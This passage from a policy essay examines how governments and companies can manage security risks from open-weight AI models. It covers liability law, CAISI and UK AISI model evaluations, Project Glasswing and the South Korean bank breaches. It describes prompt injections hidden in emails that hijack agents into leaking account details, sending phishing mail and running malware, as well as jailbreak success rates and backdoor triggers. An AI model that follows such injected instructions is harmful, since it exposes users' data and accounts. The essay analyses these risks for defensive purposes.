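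A manufacturer can also be liable if it could have supplied a security update and didn't, even if the product was safe when it was sold. This gives the Lyon company a financial reason to keep its copy of Qwen up to date even if no regulator checks.

*The Open Weight Paradox* treats companies that deploy modified models as liable under the directive. This is right for companies that supply a product, but less so for those that only use a model internally. The directive covers only some kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal files. Only individuals, not companies, can claim, and financial loss or a breach of privacy isn't enough by itself.

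### A bank with a faulty model

Suppose a German bank uses a fine-tuned copy of Qwen to read customers' emails and look up their accounts. In January 2027, researchers publish an attack in which instructions hidden in an email make this version of Qwen send account details to a stranger. Who has to act depends largely on whether the bank built the assistant or bought it.

| | The bank fine-tuned Qwen itself | A Munich company sold the bank the assistant, which runs on the bank's servers |
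|---|---|---|
| Who must learn of the flaw | The bank | The Munich company and the bank |
| Who must act | The bank | The bank must protect its data; the company must report the flaw if attackers are exploiting it |
| Who pays for the repair | The bank | Whoever the contract makes responsible |
| Who compensates customers | The bank | Usually the bank, which may try to recover the money from the company |

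If the bank made the assistant for its own staff, the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply, because the bank never put the assistant on the market. But since January 2025 another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has required banks to keep an inventory of their computer systems, deal with vulnerabilities and report major incidents. So the bank should know that it runs Qwen, but nobody has to send it the researchers' findings. Alibaba doesn't know that the bank has a copy, so the bank's security staff have to follow the news about every model they use.

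If the bank bought the assistant, the Munich company is the manufacturer. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting the flaw, and it must also tell affected users. In January 2027 the Act doesn't yet require the company to supply a security update, so the bank would have to rely on its contract to get one. In either case the bank should stop the assistant from reading outside emails until somebody has repaired and tested it.

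The Product Liability Directive would do little for the customers, because a leak of account details isn't the kind of damage it covers. They could claim compensation under data protection law if the bank had failed to secure their information. The bank couldn't easily recover the cost of those claims from Alibaba, because it got the model for free under an open licence, and such licences normally exclude any warranty.

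### Cost, paperwork and closed suppliers

These duties are hardest on small companies. A start-up with six programmers may have nobody to trace which earlier models a model was built from, whereas a large bank already employs people to track its software. Remler said the administration might worry that action against Chinese models could hurt start-ups that rely on them. The Commission wrote its guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act mainly for smaller companies and included 67 practical examples, but according to cyberresilienceact.eu, many of these companies still don't know how to comply.

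Regulators could reduce the burden by requiring less of a company that uses a model to write advertisements than of one that lets it handle payments. A small company could also use an inference provider that keeps the records and installs the fixes for all its customers. The company would still need to know which provider and model it uses, but the provider could keep track of which earlier models that model was built from.

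A bill of materials helps companies tell which warnings concern them. In December 2021 a serious flaw in Log4j, a free software library, sent companies searching for weeks through products they hadn't known contained it. An inventory would have shortened the search. Another objection is that companies will fill in forms without making anything safer, since a company could list Kimi K2.5 correctly and then ignore every warning about it. A deadline with a test would make it harder for companies to do nothing beyond the inventory.

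DoorDash was checking its model files and restricting what its models could do before any law required it. A legal duty would add little for a company like that. It is meant for less careful companies, of which there may be many. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies and utilities ignore security to save money up front.

The duties could also push companies towards closed models. A company that runs its own copy of Qwen has to find and install every fix, while OpenAI repairs its models for all its customers at once. A small firm might reasonably decide that paying more per token is cheaper than doing this work. It would then depend on a supplier that could cut it off, and it would lose the freedom to adapt the model, which Airbnb told the House investigators was a reason for choosing open weights.

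Applying the same duties to closed models would make this less likely. CMS points out that a supplier's update can change the security of a customer's product overnight, so users of closed models also need to record versions and repeat tests. Companies could also sell maintained versions of open-weight models, as some already do with the free operating system Linux. The customer would pay for the maintenance but could keep the weights and change supplier.

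Even a well-designed duty works only on companies that obey the law or fear a fine. A ransomware gang won't list its models, respond to a notice or install a version that refuses to write attacks. *The Open Weight Paradox* also concedes that liability does not address non-commercial misuse. Even if the German bank repairs its assistant so that the gang can't hijack it, the gang can still use its own copy of Qwen to look for another way into the bank.

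## Public testing and defence that need no help from the developer

Governments don't need Alibaba's help to protect people from a gang that is running its own copy of Qwen. Officials can download the same weights and test what the model can do. They can also help banks and hospitals repair their systems before criminals find a way in. These measures don't require changing the model, so they work whether the developer cooperates, refuses or has gone out of business.

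### How governments test a foreign model

CAISI tests Chinese models, as President Trump's AI Action Plan requires. It normally loads the weights onto its own cloud servers, uses the developer's recommended settings and gives every model the same tools and token budget. Because the testers use the same weights as everyone else, the developer can't recognise them and show them a better-behaved model.

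For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used nine sets of tasks in cybersecurity, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It combined the scores with item response theory, a method from psychology for marking exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then puts the models on a scale where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are about 13 times those of DeepSeek's model. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about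 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and included a private one in which models rewrite a program in another language. V4 Pro scored 44% on that test and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, although the two were almost level on some public mathematics problems. A bank that read only DeepSeek's report would probably have expected too much of the model.

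In an earlier evaluation, in September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on safety as well as ability. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their work. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

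There is some reason to be cautious about these comparisons, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the 2025 results as proof that American AI dominates. But CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers. In 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests, though in 2025 it had reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. Researchers in other countries can also download the weights and repeat the tests.

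UK AISI measures how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding the closed model whose results it matches and counting the months between their releases. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as a Claude model from February, a gap of about four months. On longer simulated attacks, which take many steps, it matched one from the previous November, a gap of about seven months.

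The two institutes published their joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. CAISI reports that Kimi K3, tested on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so paying customers would not have got the same help. They also ran fewer tests than usual because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, which makes their overall estimate less certain. Even so, the results gave companies some idea of the model's abilities before criminals could download it.

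### What changed after the tests

There is no public sign that DeepSeek fixed R1-0528 because of CAISI's findings, and Moonshot published Kimi K3 on the day it had promised. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist hijacking better than earlier Chinese models, but it comes from a different company, which may have made that improvement for its own customers.

The warnings don't seem to have put many users off. Downloads of DeepSeek models had already grown by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, and by the following August open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were handling most American requests on OpenRouter. Many of those users may never have heard of CAISI, and others may have read its report and decided that hijacking didn't matter for a task such as summarising restaurant reviews.

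Officials have paid more attention to the tests. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to help test AI for USAi, the General Services Administration's service offering AI tools to federal agencies. Agencies could then learn about a model's weaknesses before they use it. The House Homeland Security Committee cited CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it argued for restrictions on Chinese models. So far the tests have given buyers and politicians better information but have not made any developer fix anything.

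### What a test can miss

A test can prove that a model does something harmful, but it can't prove that the model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose a backdoor responds to three particular words in a particular order. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion such phrases, and a laboratory that tried a million a day would need about 2,700 years to test them all.

Testers find more problems when they know where to look. CrowdStrike found R1's insecure code because it guessed that politically sensitive subjects might affect the model. Open weights help with this because researchers can study the model's internal calculations, or retrain it and see whether anything unexpected appears. But these methods can miss a backdoor, so a bank should still limit what a model can do with its customers' accounts, even if CAISI's results were good.

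Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests are a poor guide to misuse, because criminals can remove the safeguards from their own copies. A high refusal score is useful to a company that offers the model through a public chatbot, but a hospital worried about ransomware gangs should look at tests of what the model can do.

### Project Glasswing

If closed models become able to do something dangerous a few months before open-weight models do, defenders can use those months to prepare. Anthropic has made the largest attempt at this so far. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company didn't release it to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that make or maintain important software.

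Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing Mythos Preview as unusually powerful, but an outside analysis supports that description. Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in building working attacks.

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them that serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. There is no public total of how many of the more than 10,000 flaws the partners have repaired.

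The record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for flaws of every severity that Mythos Preview and other Claude models had found by 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The reviewers confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
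| Anthropic or the reviewers told the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The number of reports was still growing, so many were recent and the final share should be higher. But finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The 629 fixes protect only people who have installed them.

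Outsiders have questioned the figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without enough detail. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings with those of the maintainers. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard claimed 421 fixes in September while its detailed list showed 202. Garrity has an interest because he works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but he took his numbers from Anthropic's published records. Even if the partners' count is inflated to a similar degree, they found several thousand serious flaws.

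The choice of partners raised another objection. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe pointed out that attackers could download GLM-5.2 while most defenders had no access to Mythos. A small hospital benefits when its software vendor uses Mythos to fix the software, but the hospital couldn't use Mythos to check its own network. Giving more defenders access would help, though each new user might leak or misuse the model. On 6 October, Anthropic opened a wider programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

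Z.ai put the weights of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face on 28 August, 143 days after the Mythos announcement. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged the two models comparable at building complete attacks.

### What four months is enough for

Time runs out quickly because a flaw has to go through several steps after somebody finds it. Suppose that defenders have a lead of 120 days, about four months, and find flaws at a steady rate throughout. Suppose too that it takes three weeks to check and report each flaw and two weeks to fix it. The two weeks is Anthropic's average for serious flaws, while the other numbers are invented. If an organisation takes i days to install a fix, the share of flaws it has closed before the lead ends is

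(120 − 35 − i) / 120

or zero if that is negative. The table also gives the result for a lead of 180 days.

| Time to install a fix | Closed in time with a 120-day lead | Closed in time with a 180-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 65% | 77% |
| 30 days | 46% | 64% |
| 60 days | 21% | 47% |
| 90 days | 0% | 31% |

An organisation that takes three months to install updates gets nothing from a four-month lead, even for flaws found on the first day. Installing them in 30 days would gain it as much time as if the Chinese developer had waited another two months. A European government can't make Z.ai wait, but it can require a power company to install urgent fixes within a month.

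The real results are likely to be worse than those in the table, because maintainers had not fixed most reported flaws several months into the project. But an attacker has to find the same flaws, and defenders can look for the most dangerous ones first.

A fix can also put organisations that are slow to install it at greater risk for a while. An attacker can compare the corrected program with the old one to see what changed, then attack anyone still running the old version. Capable models speed this up. In Anthropic's tests, a small version of GLM-5.3 turned two known flaws into a working attack for about $20. This is a good reason to spend public money on installing updates as well as finding flaws. Anthropic says it is shifting its own support in that direction.

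Some systems, such as old medical equipment, may never get an update. Even before anyone finds a flaw, their owners can disconnect them from the internet, require a second proof of identity at login and keep records of who has used them.

### The breaches in South Korea

Attacks on South Korean banks provided an early test of such measures. Over several days in late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into systems at seven financial companies, including three of the country's largest commercial banks. More than 67,000 people were affected, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). Yegaram, a savings bank, lost records on about 40,000 people, and Shinhan Bank lost records on about 25,700. Two more banks detected attempts but had not confirmed any leak.

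The stolen data included names, phone numbers, national identity numbers, incomes and loan limits. The country's chief financial regulator said there was no sign that the thieves had taken data they could use directly to make payments. But they could still call a customer, quote her real loan application and persuade her to install a malicious app.

Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* reported in early October that the authorities had not established that AI had carried out the attacks. Investigators did find traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-language tool that looks for weaknesses in a network and plans ways to exploit them, on a server that the attacker had probably used. Its author published it for security testing, and it can use models from DeepSeek, OpenAI or Anthropic.

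CrowdStrike later examined two servers that it linked to the attacker, one of which had publicly accessible files. According to Punto Informatico's *Hacker usa l'AI per attaccare le banche, ma Claude lo tradisce*, it found that he had run ARTEX mainly on the open-weight model DeepSeek v4.1-flash. He had also used GLM-5.3, xAI's Grok 4.6 and Anthropic's Claude Code. CrowdStrike couldn't tell how much the AI had done by itself. Adam Meyers, who leads its intelligence work, thought the attacker had limited skills and probably couldn't have managed the campaign without AI.

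The files also contained personal details that pointed to a man in Guangdong, in southern China, but CrowdStrike could not tie him to the attacks (Colliander, *AI-attacker mot finansbolag och banker*, 2026). In The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), a professor of information security warned against blaming China on the basis of a Chinese-language tool, since anyone in the world can download one.

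Better refusals in DeepSeek's model might not have stopped the attacker, because he had access to several other models, two of them closed. ARTEX's author stopped maintaining it on 8 October and said he would no longer publish its code, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

The attacker exploited ordinary weaknesses in systems for employees, contractors and loan agents instead of the banks' core networks. At Shinhan, the target was a service for loan brokers. One likely technique was credential stuffing, in which an attacker automatically tries usernames and passwords stolen from one site on others. Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks* reports that the authorities blamed weak checks on who was logging in and said that firms kept too much data and let too many people see it. Shinhan took 15 hours to notice the breach, Hana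 Bank almost 42 and KB Kookmin Bank nearly 68.

Ordinary defences would probably have prevented much of this. A stolen password is of little use if logging in also requires a code from the owner's phone. Limits on login attempts would have slowed an automated tool, and deleting old loan applications would have kept them from being stolen. It's impossible to be sure until investigators publish a full account of each break-in, because ARTEX may also have found software flaws that these measures wouldn't have covered. A lack of money doesn't seem to have been the main problem, at least for the big banks. Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana together spent nearly 124 billion won, about $92 million, on information security in the previous year, but the attacker got in through peripheral systems that were less protected.

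South Korean regulators could respond without DeepSeek's help. They sent about 500 financial firms the internet addresses the attacker had used, and gave them until Thursday 8 October to check their systems and report back. AI could still change what counts as an adequate defence. If it lets one person with modest skills try dozens of firms in a week, criminals will reach weak systems that nobody previously had time to attack. A bank that takes three days to notice an intruder will then lose data more often, even if the intruder's methods are old.

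### Screening DNA orders

Governments can defend against biological misuse in a similar way, by controlling a step that a model can't do for the user. Someone who gets instructions for a dangerous virus from a model still has to make it, and may need to order DNA from a company. Many suppliers compare each order with the DNA of known pathogens and check who the customer is. This works whichever model gave the advice, which matters because CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. But screening is voluntary in much of the world, so a customer can look for a supplier that doesn't do it. AI may also help people disguise an order. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them, although updated software caught most. Governments can make screening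 compulsory for domestic suppliers and for laboratories they fund, but would need agreements with other countries to cover foreign suppliers. Screening also doesn't stop someone who obtains a pathogen without ordering DNA.

### Public money for domestic open models

A government can also try to move its companies from foreign open-weight models to domestic ones. If Airbnb used an American model instead of Qwen, the American government could require the model's developer to test it before release, publish notices about flaws and supply fixes for a set number of years. In their November report, the House chairmen recommended building an American alternative. They argue that American developers can't match the prices of Chinese developers, who sustain heavy losses with the help of state investors and subsidised computing.

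Several governments already support open models. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, about $150 million over five years to build open models for science. The next month, Swiss public universities released Apertus, a model with open weights, data and code that they had trained on a national supercomputer. Apertus was much less capable than the best commercial models, so a company that wanted an alternative to Qwen might not have found it good enough.

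Keeping up with the best open-weight models would cost much more, because a leading model can take hundreds of millions of dollars to train and is out of date within months. A government that paid $300 million for a new model every six months would spend $600 million a year, not counting the cost of running the models. That is about an eighth of what Congress set aside to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, so a rich country could afford it, but a small one would have to share the cost with others.

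A government could spend less by buying open models for its own departments, or by giving developers time on public computers. It could also pay for work that private developers tend to neglect, such as filtering dangerous material from the training data and maintaining old versions. If it does, it should make the funding conditional on that work. The government could punish a subsidised developer more easily than Moonshot for releasing an untested model, but the model's weights would be just as hard to recall.

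Users also might not switch. A leading German technology company dropped Mistral's models for Chinese ones in October 2026, even though European regulators can enforce rules against Mistral far more easily than against Chinese developers. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, so companies like it might switch quickly if a domestic model were as good and as cheap. Companies that have fine-tuned a model would need a stronger reason to switch.

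The main objection is that public support adds to the supply of capable open models, which criminals and foreign armies can use too. How much this matters depends on what people can already download. An American model that hacks no better than GLM-5.3 adds little to what a criminal already has, while a bank that adopts it gains a developer that has to answer its own government's letters. But a subsidised model that was much better at hacking than GLM-5.3 would take away some of the months that defenders need to install their updates. A government should therefore pay for models that are cheap, well maintained and good at ordinary work, but not for the release of any that exceed existing open models in dangerous abilities. This won't always be easy, because a model that gets better at finding mistakes in a customer's program usually gets better at finding them in other people's programs too.
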